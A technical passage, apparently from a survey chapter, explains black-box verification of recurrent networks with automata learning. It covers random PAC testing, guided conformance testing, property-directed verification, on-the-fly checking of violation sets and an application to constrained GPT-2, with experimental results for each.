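The network therefore passes about 60% of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the violations have a total probability far below ε = 0.005. But the probability bound gives no protection against someone who can choose the input, because they can trigger the fault every time by starting with ten o's.

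An ordinary change in the inputs can also invalidate the bound. The last column below shows how often the fault would occur if 90% of letters were o and the stopping probability stayed the same.

| Opening o's needed | Probability in the test | Chance that 1,476 words find it | Probability if 90% of letters are o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 | over 99.9% | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.0017 | 92% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.00034 | 40% | 0.12 |
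| 15 | 0.0000063 | 0.9% | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.00000012 | 0.02% | 0.015 |

The test would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs only after 20 opening o's, but under the new distribution that fault would affect 1.5% of words, three times the tolerated error.

If no word is more than c times as likely under a new distribution as in the test, the violation probability under the new distribution is at most cε. In this example no such c exists, because each additional o multiplies a word's likelihood relative to the test by 1.8. If words had at most ten letters, c would be 1.8^10, or about 357, and the bound would be useless because it would exceed 1.

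Drawing the test words from records of actual use makes the bound more relevant if future inputs resemble past ones. The records may still lack rare but harmful sequences.

### Letting the surrogate choose the test words

Random sampling also does not use what the learner has already discovered about the network. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) uses the current hypothesis to choose the test words. This approach, called model-guided conformance testing, needs only the network's yes/no answers. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) describes the experiments in detail and uses two such methods.

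- The random-W method starts with a word that leads to a chosen state of the hypothesis, adds random letters, and finishes with an ending that distinguishes between states. It therefore reaches states that random words seldom visit.
- The transition-focus method builds a word one letter at a time and prefers letters that change the state of the hypothesis. At a typical setting, it picks such a letter 80% of the time. It compares the network with the hypothesis after every letter.

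Muškardin compared guided testing with two other ways of finding counterexamples for L*: random sampling with Angluin's sample sizes, and the partition of hidden states by Weiss and colleagues. The networks had two layers of 50 units and had learned the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages that are common benchmarks. Every network classified all its training and test words correctly. The table shows the number of states in the automaton that each method produced within 500 seconds.

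| Language | Partition | Random sampling | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Because L* adds states only when the network's outputs require them, Muškardin treats an automaton's size as a measure of accuracy. However, size does not indicate how often two automata differ on ordinary words. The automata with 5 and 3,945 states for the third language may well agree on almost every random word.

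In a separate run on the third language, guided testing and random sampling both reached the intended five-state automaton after two counterexamples, each found within ten tests. The next counterexample had to be a word that the network itself misclassified. Guided testing found one after 1,428 tests, while random sampling needed 33,929. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the third round of random sampling would have drawn only 6,685 words, so it would probably have accepted the five-state automaton.

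After that first error, guided testing needed between 4 and 124 tests for each further counterexample, and the automaton grew to 431 states. Random sampling needed another 20,143 and 30,111 tests for its next two counterexamples and then stopped with an automaton of 46 states. The larger automaton contained more information about where the network went wrong.

The second experiment tested whether two other methods could refute a surrogate that had already passed a random test. The network had learned balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z. The random test used ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, and its words had 4 to 20 letters, all equally likely. It found two counterexamples, the second after 2,163 words, and accepted the next hypothesis. Starting from that hypothesis, the random-W method found six counterexamples after 15 to 354 tests each. The transition-focus method also found six, after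 1 to 14 tests each, and the first was "((()p))".

If the surrogate's error was below 0.001, refuting it with random words would take more than 1,000 tests on average. The quick refutations came from words that the random test seldom draws, so they do not contradict the PAC guarantee. With 28 symbols, only about one random word in 800 begins with two opening brackets. Muškardin warns that a PAC guarantee can create a false sense of security if the sampling distribution does not match actual use, and recommends guided testing when the pattern of use is unknown.

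The transition-focus method did so well partly because it suited the problem. It favors letters that change the hypothesis's state, and in the bracket language only the brackets do. This preference would be a disadvantage if a network's errors depended on letters that leave the state unchanged.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also found that the number of violations detected depends on how the test words are chosen. In one comparison on the same set of networks and properties, words generated from the hypothesis revealed 109 violations, random words revealed 94, and words for which the network's classification was uncertain revealed 30.

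Guided testing does not provide this form of PAC guarantee, because each new hypothesis changes the distribution of test words. As with the partition of hidden states, a verifier can draw a fresh random sample after the search to bound the error probability under that sample's distribution.

A surrogate can have an extremely low measured error and still be easy to refute. In the 2023 TAYSIR competition, participants extracted simple models from trained networks, and the models were scored on data the participants had not seen. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning entry. For one network, the extracted automaton had 18 states and an error rate of 0.0002% on the hidden data, or two words in a million. A stronger test still found many counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially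 when the learner used them.

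## Checking the property while the automaton is being learned

A surrogate that reproduces every error of a network can grow to thousands of states, and much of that detail may be irrelevant to the property. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore check each intermediate automaton against the property as soon as the learner proposes it. They call this property-directed verification and compare it with two simpler methods.

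### Random testing and learning first

Random testing draws words from a fixed distribution and stops at the first violation. If it finds none in the planned number of words, it returns "satisfied", with the statistical guarantee described in the previous section. This method needs no surrogate, but it does not use information from earlier words about the network.

The second method, learn-then-check, extracts an automaton from the network and then model-checks it once. Errors in the automaton can make either verdict wrong, as happened with the spurious violations of the cruise control network. The verifier must also decide in advance how accurate the automaton has to be, even though a much less accurate one might have been enough to find a violation. Any extraction method can supply the automaton. The first version of the paper, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*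 (2020), used L* with Angluin's random tests in place of equivalence queries.

### The property-directed loop

Property-directed verification also runs L*, but it replaces the equivalence query with model checking, followed by random sampling if necessary. R is the network, A is the property automaton, and H is the current hypothesis.

1. L* asks membership queries until its observation table yields a hypothesis H.
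2. A model checker decides whether L(H) ⊆ L(A).
3. If the inclusion fails, the model checker returns a word that H accepts and A forbids. The verifier runs the network on this word. If the network accepts it, the verifier reports a violation and stops. If the network rejects it, the violation is spurious, and the word goes to L* as a counterexample. The loop returns to step 1.
4. If the inclusion holds, the verifier samples random words and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. Such a word goes to L* as a counterexample, and the loop returns to step 1. If the sample contains none, the verdict is "satisfied".

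For the toy network and the property "never two o in a row", the loop ends in the first round. L* proposes the two-state parity automaton after five membership queries, and the model checker returns "oo". The network accepts "oo", so the verifier reports it as a violation without drawing any random words.

The other branches occur with different networks. Suppose a network accepts exactly the words without two consecutive o's, and therefore satisfies the property. The first hypothesis accepts every word, so the model checker again returns "oo". The network rejects "oo", so the violation is spurious, and L* uses it to build the correct three-state automaton. That automaton passes the model check, and a random sample then shows no disagreement with the network. Here, model checking produced "oo" and one query to the network showed that it was a counterexample to the hypothesis, whereas the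 earlier run of L* on this language needed an equivalence query to find it.

Now suppose that a network accepts exactly the words that contain "oo". It rejects the empty word, "o" and "c", so the first hypothesis rejects everything and satisfies the property trivially. Only sampling can show that this hypothesis is wrong. If sampling draws "coo", which the network accepts, L* refines its table and proposes a three-state automaton. The model checker then returns "oo", which the network also accepts, confirming the violation.

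In this last run, "coo" already violated the property, but step 4 compares it only with the hypothesis. The published algorithm therefore passes it to L* and needs another round to report a violation. Also checking every queried word against the property would have ended the run sooner.

Step 4 tests only whether H accepts every word the network accepts. H may also accept words the network rejects, as long as they satisfy the property. The surrogate can therefore remain simpler than the network, whereas learn-then-check tests for agreement in both directions.

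### What the two verdicts guarantee

A reported violation is certain. The model checker has established that the property forbids the word, and the network has accepted it.

A "satisfied" verdict is statistical, for the reason given in the previous section: H rejects every word that A forbids, so every violation is also a disagreement between the network and H. The final sample only has to bound one kind of disagreement, the words that the network accepts and H rejects:

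P(L(R) \ L(A)) ≤ P(L(R) \ L(H)) < ε

The backslash means "without". The last inequality holds with confidence at least 1 − δ. Because the loop may sample in several rounds, the implementation uses Angluin's sample sizes, which grow with each round.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues do not claim that the loop always ends, because L* may run forever if the network's language is not regular. In practice a time limit stops the run, and the only result is then that no violation has been confirmed.

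The loop adapts black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) devised in *Black Box Checking* for systems whose internal structure the tester cannot see, such as telephone switches. Their method assumes that the tester can return the system to its starting state, that the system is deterministic, and that it has at most n states, for some known n. An RNN easily meets the first two conditions, since every run can start from the same initial hidden state. The third is a problem because a bound such as 2^2048 is too large to be useful in practice.

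Even with a small bound, certainty can require a great many tests. Peled and colleagues prove this with a "combination lock", an automaton with n states in which a forbidden action becomes possible only after a code of n − 1 letters. Each correct letter advances the lock by one state, and each wrong letter sends it back to the start. An alphabet of p letters gives p^(n−1) possible codes, which is a million for ten letters and seven states. A tester who has left one out cannot tell a harmless system from a lock with exactly that code.

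The property does not help to find such a code. Until L* processes a word that contains the code, the hypothesis lacks the forbidden action and passes every model check, so only random sampling can find the fault. The network in the previous section that failed only after ten opening o's presents the same problem.

### Violations found in 138 tests

To compare the three methods, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states over five letters and trained an LSTM on words labelled by each. They kept only the networks that classified more than 95% of their training words correctly. For each network they then created up to five properties by turning some of the DFA's rejecting states into accepting ones, which gave 138 properties. Each property therefore allows every word in the DFA's language and some others. A perfectly trained network would satisfy all of them, so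 every violation is a training error in which the network accepts a word that the property doesn't allow.

Each method had a ten-minute limit per property, with ε and δ set to 0.0005. The first three result columns are averages, and the length refers to the violations found.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Queries to the network | Length of violation | Properties with a violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
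| Random testing | 92 | 286,063 | 111 | 122 |
| Learn-then-check | 444 | 3,701,916 | 7 | 30 |
| Property-directed | 21 | 28,318 | 11 | 109 |

The final automaton had 26 states on average with property-directed verification and 319 with learn-then-check. This is partly because the property-directed loop stops at the first confirmed violation, often long before the surrogate is accurate.

Random testing found the most violations, so at least 122 of the 138 properties were broken, and property-directed verification missed at least 13 of these. The misses need not contradict the method's guarantee, which allows violations with a total probability below one in 2,000. Property-directed verification uses about 16,600 words in its first random test, whereas random testing could continue for the full ten minutes and find much rarer violations.

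But random testing could hardly have confirmed a property in this set-up. Its sample size came from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires 16.6 million words at these settings, or almost an hour and a half of testing at the table's average speed of about 3,100 words per second. With the formula the other two methods used, which requires fewer words, it could have returned "satisfied" within seconds, but it would also have stopped earlier on some of the properties it refuted.

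The benchmark was also unfavourable to learn-then-check. Weiss and colleagues found that networks with scattered training errors are the hardest to imitate with a small automaton, and an ε of 0.0005 requires a very close imitation. Khmelnitsky and colleagues do not say how many of learn-then-check's 108 unsuccessful runs were timeouts, spurious violations or mistaken "satisfied" verdicts. A looser ε or a different extraction method might have narrowed the gap.

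Since at most 16 properties held, the experiment mainly measures how quickly each method finds violations. It provides little evidence about how well property-directed verification confirms true properties.

The short violations are a practical advantage over random testing, because an engineer can examine a word of 11 letters more easily than one of 111. The shortest violation in a surrogate never visits the same pair of surrogate and property states twice, so a small surrogate tends to yield a short word.

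### Where the sampled words come from

The loop relies on sampled words whenever a hypothesis passes the model check, so Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested three ways of choosing those words on the same networks and properties.

- Random words come from the fixed distribution used so far.
- Hypothesis-based words come from an algorithm that samples words from a DFA. The researchers drew both words that the hypothesis accepts and words that it rejects, and adjusted the algorithm to avoid drawing the same word repeatedly.
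- Network-based words come from a search through the tree of all words, in which each word branches into its one-letter extensions. The search prefers words whose output val(w) is close to the threshold of 0.5, according to the score 1/|val(w) − 0.5|.

| Words | Average time (seconds) | Queries to the network | Properties with a violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89 | 14,647 | 94 |
| Hypothesis-based | 38 | 12,857 | 109 |
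| Network-based | 177 | 34,260 | 30 |

These runs had a limit of five minutes on an ordinary processor, so their times are not comparable with those in the first experiment, which ran on a GPU server. The network-based search did poorly because its score does not guide it towards likely mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge. A network may classify a word correctly with low confidence or incorrectly with high confidence.

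A verifier who uses hypothesis-based or network-based words should test a fresh random sample before reporting "satisfied", as with the guided testing in the previous section.

### Contact sequences

Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained the second set of networks for contact tracing, which involves checking whether an infection could have passed along a sequence of people. Each meeting in the sequence must come after the one before. If A met B at nine o'clock and B met C at ten, then ABC is a valid contact sequence and CBA is not. They trained an RNN to recognise valid sequences on each of seven data sets of real encounters in households, workplaces, a school, a hospital and a conference. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data.

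The property required only that every two neighbours in an accepted sequence had met, regardless of when. A violation means that the network accepted a sequence in which two neighbours had never met.

All three methods found a violation in all seven networks. Property-directed verification took 0.41 seconds on average and random testing 0.48 seconds. Learn-then-check took almost 11 minutes and built automata with 124 states on average, whereas the property-directed surrogates had only two states. A two-state surrogate models who met whom very poorly, but it was enough to yield a word that the network wrongly accepts.

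Random testing was just as fast here, but property-directed verification found shorter violations. They always consisted of two people who had never met, which identifies the invented contact immediately. The sequences from random testing averaged about 13 people, and one had 71.

However, the training sequences had lengths between 5 and 15, so a word of two people is shorter than any the network was trained on. The network's error on that word may be weak evidence of how it handles longer sequences. For two of the networks, random testing found violations of length 5 and 7, so those networks also err on lengths within the training range.

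### From one violation to a family

A surrogate can also show that a violation belongs to a pattern. Suppose the violation is w₁w₂, and reading w₁ leads to some pair of surrogate and property states. If a further word ℓ leads from that pair back to itself, the two automata cannot distinguish w₁ from w₁ℓ, or from w₁ followed by any number of copies of ℓ. The surrogate therefore accepts, and the property forbids, every word of the form

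w₁ ℓⁿ w₂

For the toy network and the violation "oo", the letter c leads from (*even*, *clear*) back to the same pair, so any number of c's followed by "oo" is also a violation on the surrogate. These strings are all violations on the network too, since c never changes the parity.

The network may not classify words as the surrogate does when a loop is repeated. For each loop, Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore run the network on the words that repeat it 1 to 100 times, and they report a "faulty flow" if more than 20 of these words are violations. In one case the violation was "abcee", and the surrogate had a loop on "abce". The network wrongly accepted all 100 words made by repeating "abce" and adding a final "e", the longest of which has 401 letters.

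The procedure found a faulty flow for 81 of the 109 violations from the main experiment. The threshold is lenient, because it allows up to 79 of the 100 words to be harmless. Even 100 violations out of 100 do not prove that the pattern continues forever, but they suggest that the network mishandles a repeated part of the input. This is more useful for finding the cause than a single misclassified word.

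### Robustness to edits

The conference paper *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) applies the loop to robustness. The user picks a word that the network accepts and a distance r. As in the first section, the verifier inverts the network's answers and uses an automaton that forbids exactly the words within distance r of the chosen word.

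For the Hamming distance, this automaton only needs to track the position in the word and the number of changes so far. Each letter advances the position, and a letter that differs from the original also raises the count. If the count exceeds r or the length differs from the original, the word lies outside the neighbourhood. For a word of 500 letters over a two-letter alphabet and r = 5, about 3,000 states are enough, although the neighbourhood contains about 258 billion words. Edit distance needs a more complex construction, because an insertion or deletion shifts all later positions.

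The toy example uses the word "cc" and a Hamming distance of 1. The inverted network accepts words with an odd number of o's, and L* learns this language exactly. The model checker then finds "oc" or "co", which is in the neighbourhood, and one query confirms that the network rejects it.

A "satisfied" verdict on adversarial robustness can mean very little for a long word. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a network ε-adversarially robust if the misclassified neighbours have a total probability below ε, measured over all random words. With two letters and r = 5, the neighbourhood of a 50-letter word contains about 2.4 million of the 2^50 words of that length, or about two in a billion. A network that misclassified all of them would still count as robust at ε = 0.01. The bound is informative only if the verifier draws the test words from the neighbourhood itself, so that ε limits the share of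 neighbours that the network misclassifies. The two sampling methods in the paper's comparison do this. One edits the original word at random, and the other generates words from the neighbourhood automaton.

The comparison used networks trained on four simple languages, with 200 test words per language, distances of 1 to 5, and ε and δ at 0.01. In one language, the valid words have even length and the allowed changes are substitutions. Two others describe a communication protocol and an online shop, and the allowed changes are insertions of a dummy letter that has no effect. The networks had learned their languages with 100% accuracy, and all three methods reported them robust.

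On the first two languages, property-directed verification took 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 24.0 seconds for random edits and 32.5 seconds for words from the neighbourhood automaton. On the protocol and the shop, it usually took 10 to 20 seconds regardless of word length, while sampling time grew in proportion to the length. In all these languages, the allowed changes leave the correct answer unchanged by design, so the experiment tests how fast each method confirms robustness but not how well it finds adversarial examples.

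### Extensions since 2022

The strongest recent evidence for checking every hypothesis comes from ordinary software. In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) simulated 77 state machines that earlier projects had learned from network protocols and industrial controllers. When the learner could recover the full model, checking every hypothesis found violations with about 3% of the queries needed when checking only the final model. On a set of controller benchmarks where the learner often could not recover the full model, checking every hypothesis still found 96% of the violations.

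*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a controller with 3,966 states. Hypotheses with 29 states on average were enough to show that it violated 5 of its 17 properties. The systems tested are finite-state machines, so the percentages may not carry over to neural networks.

Pellen and colleagues also add a runtime monitor, which checks every query against the property as soon as the system answers. This fixes a flaw in step 4, where the original loop can miss a violation that a query has already revealed. In the 2025 version, the monitor checked only the learner's own queries and reduced the number of queries by about 5%. On the toy network, it would report "oo" while L* was still filling its first table.

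Other work uses different kinds of surrogate. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) extends the loop to systems that respond at random. Khmelnitsky and colleagues had proposed register automata, which can store input values, for networks that read numbers instead of letters from a finite alphabet. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built such a loop for LSTMs and transformers in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*. The loop learns a register automaton, searches for a small change to an input sequence that flips the automaton's output, and then runs the network on the changed sequence.

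They ran it on 19 tasks with two networks per task and five distance measures, for a total of 190 runs. In 142 runs, replaying a change on the network confirmed that it flipped the answer. In 38, the loop accepted a robust surrogate, and 10 were inconclusive. The replay step mattered because it discarded 1,837 spurious changes in the runs that reached a verdict. A single substitution flipped the network's answer in 35 of 38 configurations under Hamming distance, and a single edit did so in 36 of 38 under edit distance. Both distances count any replacement of a number as one change, however large, so these results do not show that tiny disturbances would have the same effect.

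A "robust" verdict in this loop is weaker than "satisfied" in property-directed verification. Hong and colleagues bound how often the network and the surrogate disagree on random sequences, and they check that the surrogate's answer is stable around the sampled sequences. The network may still change its answer on a nearby sequence where the surrogate's answer stays the same, and the guarantee does not bound how often this happens.

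## Learning the set of violations directly

The surrogates so far have all imitated the network. On-the-fly checking, which Mayr and colleagues proposed in 2020, learns an automaton for the violations alone, the words that the network accepts and the property forbids. If S is the set of words that the property allows, the learner's target is

V = L(R) \ S

The network satisfies the property exactly when V is empty. An automaton for the empty set needs only one state, which rejects every word, even if no finite automaton can recognize the network's own language.

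### One query, two checks

The learner is Bounded-L*, a version of L* that limits the number of states. Its membership queries now test whether a word belongs to V. A short program answers each query by running the network on the word and checking the word against the property. It returns "yes" only if the network accepts the word and the property forbids it. The method needs no automaton for the network or the property, and no model checker.

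For the toy network and the property "never two o in a row", the first observation table contains the words λ, o and c. None of them is a violation, because the network rejects o and the property allows λ and c, which the network accepts. All three answers are therefore "no", and the first hypothesis is the empty automaton. The random test then searches for a counterexample to this hypothesis, which would be a violation.

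How soon the test finds one depends on the total probability of V. Suppose each letter has probability 0.45 and the word stops with probability 0.1 at each step. A random word then has an even number of o's with probability 0.55. To find the share of these words that obey the property, let q₁ to q₄ be the probabilities of ending in an accepted, allowed word from each of the four pairs of states in which the property is still intact:

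- from (*even*, *clear*): q₁ = 0.1 + 0.45q₁ + 0.45q₂
- from (*odd*, *warned*): q₂ = 0.45q₃
- from (*odd*, *clear*): q₃ = 0.45q₃ + 0.45q₄
- from (*even*, *warned*): q₄ = 0.1 + 0.45q₁

Words start in the first pair, and solving the equations gives q₁ = 0.245. The violations have the remaining probability, 0.55 − 0.245, or about 0.30, so the test needs three or four words on average to find a violation.

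Suppose it finds "oo". L* adds this word to the table, finds an inconsistency and builds a hypothesis automaton with three states. This automaton accepts "oo" but also "ocoo", which contains three o's and which the network rejects. Further counterexamples correct such errors until the automaton has six states, one for each combination of parity and property state.

### What each verdict proves

Suppose that the learner returns an automaton H that has passed its random test. With confidence at least 1 − δ, a random word then has a probability of at most ε of belonging to one of H and V but not the other. If H is empty, the words on which they differ are exactly the words in V, so

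P(V) ≤ ε

This is the "satisfied" verdict. Its bound is the same as the one from learning the network first and checking the surrogate afterwards.

If H is not empty, the network certainly violates the property, and we can prove this without statistics. L* makes a state accepting only if the word that labels its row has a 1 in the column λ. A 1 there means that a query on this word returned "yes", so the network accepts the word and the property forbids it. The word that labels an accepting state's row is therefore a real violation. For every other 1 in the table, the row's word followed by the column's ending is also a violation.

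The argument still holds if the learner reaches its state limit and H fails the last test. Even if H is empty, a failed test proves that a violation exists, because an empty automaton misclassifies only the words in V.

The certainty applies to the words in the table and to sampled words that returned "yes", but not to every word that H accepts. For example, the three-state hypothesis above was wrong about "ocoo". If H has passed its test, the words it wrongly includes have a total probability of at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − δ.

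A verifier who only wants to know whether the network violates the property can stop at the first "yes". Mayr and colleagues point this out but let the learner continue, because the finished automaton can show what the violations have in common.

### Where the method is blind

Until a query returns "yes", the table contains only 0s and the hypothesis is empty. Testing an empty hypothesis means drawing random words and checking each for a violation, so learning contributes nothing to a "satisfied" verdict reached this way.

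This can make the method much weaker than property-directed verification. One example is the toy network with the property "never twenty o in a row". Property-directed verification learns the two-state parity automaton from five queries. The model checker returns a word of twenty o's, and one more run of the network confirms the violation. The on-the-fly learner receives "no" for λ, o and c and tests the empty automaton. With ε = δ = 0.005, this first test samples 1,199 words. Each has a probability of about 0.0000003 of being a violation, so the test has only a 0.04% chance of finding one.

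The learner receives the same answer for a word that the network rejects as for an accepted word that the property allows, so it cannot discover the parity pattern that leads to the violation. The experiments of Khmelnitsky and colleagues did not include on-the-fly checking, so they do not show how often this loss of information matters on trained networks.

### Properties beyond finite automata

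As Khmelnitsky and colleagues observe, the method only needs a way to decide whether a given word obeys the property. The property can therefore be a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that can describe nesting of any depth, because a parser can check a single word against it. Learn-then-check may have no way to check its surrogate against such a grammar, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a regular language is contained in a context-free one.

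Mayr and colleagues tested this on the LSTM that had learned balanced brackets with a perfect validation score. They first checked it against the grammar of balanced brackets, and all five runs at each setting returned an empty automaton. At the strictest setting, with ε and δ at 0.00005, a run took 1.4 seconds on average and tested about 240,000 words. Learning an automaton for the whole network took 12 seconds at the same setting.

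They then tried two properties that the network was bound to break, because it accepts "()" and neither property allows it. One was a narrow regular pattern, and the other was a context-free language of opening brackets followed by a larger number of closing brackets. The first violation appeared within a second on average, whereas learning the network took 3 to 10 seconds. For the regular pattern, completing the automaton of violations took longer than learning the network at two of the three settings.

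A second LSTM, trained on two kinds of brackets, had a validation accuracy of 99.646%, or 177 errors in 50,000 words. With ε and δ at 0.005, one of five runs found a violation. The reported times and sample sizes imply that the other four stopped with an empty automaton within hundredths of a second. Those four would therefore have reported "satisfied" for a network that violates the property. The remedy is to lower ε, but at 0.0005 the average run took more than three and a half minutes, and some runs reached the five-minute limit.

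### Comparing two networks

The property can also be another neural network. To check whether two networks are equivalent, the learner targets their symmetric difference, the set of words that exactly one of them accepts. Each query runs both networks on the same word and returns "yes" if their answers differ. A non-empty automaton proves that the networks differ, while an empty one that passes its test shows that they disagree on a random word with probability at most ε.

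One could instead learn a surrogate for each network and compare the two surrogates. Even if the surrogates were identical, each could differ from its network with probability ε, so the bound on the disagreement would be 2ε. The direct method avoids this doubling and runs the learner only once.

Mayr and colleagues trained one LSTM network on a Tomita grammar, one of the small benchmark languages mentioned earlier, and a second on a smaller language contained in it. Both passed a check for inclusion in the grammar, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001. The learner then returned a non-empty automaton for the difference between the two networks. One of the words on which they disagreed was the empty word, which the second network rejected.

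The researchers had built the difference in, so this result shows that the method can find one, but not how well it would work on two nearly identical networks. It also shows that networks that pass the same inclusion check aren't necessarily interchangeable, since each may reject different words.

### The cruise controller

Learn-then-check had produced only spurious violations for the cruise control network, while the direct check returned an empty automaton in every run. The table gives average times, with δ at 0.01 and a 200-second limit for learning the network.

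| ε | Words in the final test | Direct check (seconds) | Learning the network (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 669 | 0.004 | 68 |
| 0.001 | 6,685 | 0.075 | 135 |
| 0.0001 | 66,847 | 0.50 | no run finished |

The direct check was so fast because it amounted to random testing. It still did better than learn-then-check, where the surrogates took thousands of times as long to build and led to the wrong conclusion.

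### Planted faults in an online shop

In the next experiment, Mayr and colleagues deliberately trained an LSTM to have known faults. They used 100,000 sequences of actions in an online shop, including some that broke two rules: a customer cannot buy when the cart is empty, and cannot press the buy button twice in a row. They overfitted the network so that it would learn the faulty sequences as valid, and it made no errors on 16,000 test sequences.

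The method found violations of both rules, but completing the automata was slow. All times are averages in seconds.

| ε | Learning the network | Rule 1: first violation | Rule 1: full automaton | Rule 2: first violation | Rule 2: full automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36 | 3.9 | 175 | 81 | 148 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 0.7 | 103 | 37 | 428 |
| 0.0001 | 31 | 2.6 | 191 | 42 | 250 |

Learning the set of violations took about 4 to 54 times as long as learning a surrogate of the network. For the second rule, finding even the first violation took longer than learning the complete surrogate. Learn-then-check would also have had to model-check the surrogate and confirm any violation on the network, but these steps are usually quick for an automaton of moderate size.

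The toy network suggests a reason. Its language needs two states, but the automaton for its violations of "never two o in a row" needs six, because it must track both the parity and the state of the property. If a network's language needs n states and the property needs k, the violations may need up to n × k. They may also need far fewer, and one state is enough if there are none. The method is therefore fastest when the network satisfies the property or when its violations need few states. Even rare violations can need many states if the words are unrelated.

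Learning the violations directly took longer, but the resulting automata explained the faults. In the automaton for the first rule, a customer can open a session, list the available products and then buy without having added anything to the cart. This path showed that listing the products during an open session always made a violation possible. The automaton for the second rule also showed violations of the first, because customers could make the double purchase without ever adding anything to the cart. A single violating sequence would not have shown either pattern as clearly.

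### Forbidden messages in Hadoop logs

The Hadoop experiment used real data with no planted faults. Hadoop's distributed file system stores data across many machines and writes a log of numbered messages, of 29 types in this dataset. Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM on about 4,900 normal logs to predict the next message. The classifier multiplies the predicted probabilities of a log's messages to get a probability for the whole log, and labels the log normal if this is above 2 × 10⁻⁷. On 33,600 test logs, half of them abnormal, it never labelled an abnormal log as normal.

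Thirteen message types never occurred in the normal training logs. The first property was that the classifier must not label a log as normal if it contains any of them. Every run found violations, after 1.3 to 5.6 seconds on average depending on the setting. Learning the full automata took 8 to 9 minutes. They showed, for example, that the classifier accepted logs with a forbidden message in one of the first two positions.

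The test logs had not revealed this. Part of the explanation may be that the threshold applies to the probability of the whole log. That probability tends to fall as the log gets longer, so a short log can contain a very unlikely message and still pass. For example, a message with probability ½ followed by one with probability one in a million gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the threshold. The verifier generated its own sequences, so such logs may never occur in practice, but accepting them is a serious fault in a detector meant to notice unusual logs.

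The second property required a log labelled normal to contain messages 4 and 21 at most five times in total. All runs returned an empty automaton. The strictest run, with ε and δ at 0.001, tested 8,295 words and took a little over four minutes.

### A network too complicated to imitate

The last case study most clearly shows the direct method succeeding where learn-then-check could not finish its learning step. A TATA-box is a six-letter stretch of DNA near the start of some genes that marks where a cell should begin copying the gene. Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM on 16,455 human DNA sequences of 50 letters each, of which 2,067 contained a TATA-box, until it classified all of them correctly. Every attempt to learn an automaton for this network ran out of time.

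The property required any sequence the network accepts to have more A's and T's than C's and G's in the six positions where the box belongs. Mayr and colleagues wrote it as a short Python program that counts letters. The averages show that the direct check returned an empty automaton in every run.

| ε and δ | Sequences in the final test | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 8,295 | 66 |
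| 0.0001 | 105,967 | 868 |

The largest test used more than six times as many sequences as the training set, but its sequences were random strings of 50 letters, which do not resemble human DNA. If all four letters are equally likely, about 34% of such strings satisfy the property. A network that rejected all random strings would also pass the check, and the two papers do not report how many random strings this network accepted. The 2020 paper concludes that the network is a probably correct approximation of the property. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the network rarely accepts a random string that the property forbids, and does not show that the network recognises strings with a TATA-box.

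The 2023 TAYSIR competition confirmed that some networks are hard to imitate. Entrants had to imitate eleven yes/no classifiers, some recurrent and some transformers. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) reports that six of them yielded automata of 2 to 10 states in under three minutes. For four others, learning ran for 3 to 21 hours and produced automata with 16,000 to 38,000 states, none of which passed a random test with ε and δ at 0.01. For the remaining network, the surrogates became larger and less accurate the longer the learner ran, and the best entry was an automaton that rejects everything.

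The competition shows that a verifier who insists on an accurate surrogate of the whole network may never get to check the property. The competition did not involve properties, so it is not evidence that a direct check would have worked on these networks.

### From violations to constrained language models

The group has since applied the same idea to language models. *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) combines GPT-2, a transformer, with an automaton that restricts which words may come next. As in on-the-fly checking, the program combines the two only when answering a query. The learner models only the combination, using a probabilistic automaton in which each state assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) develops the algebraic theory behind such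 learners.

One experiment tested for gender bias. The automaton allowed "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", followed by one of ten fields, and the researchers kept only the two most likely fields in each case. They repeated it with two settings of the tokeniser, the program that splits text into the units GPT-2 reads. The percentages are each field's share between the two remaining fields.

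| Sentence | With a space before each word | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, maths 28% |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

The most likely field varied with the tokeniser setting and was the same for the man and the woman. An analyst who tried only one setting could easily have mistaken its results for a stable feature of GPT-2.

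Carrasco and colleagues also checked whether a learned automaton reproduces the model's probabilities. They sampled 10,000 decimal numbers from GPT-2, restricted to single-digit tokens, and 10,000 from the automaton, and standard statistical tests found no significant difference. When they allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which stand for several digits, the two distributions still matched in a coarse comparison but differed clearly in a finer one.

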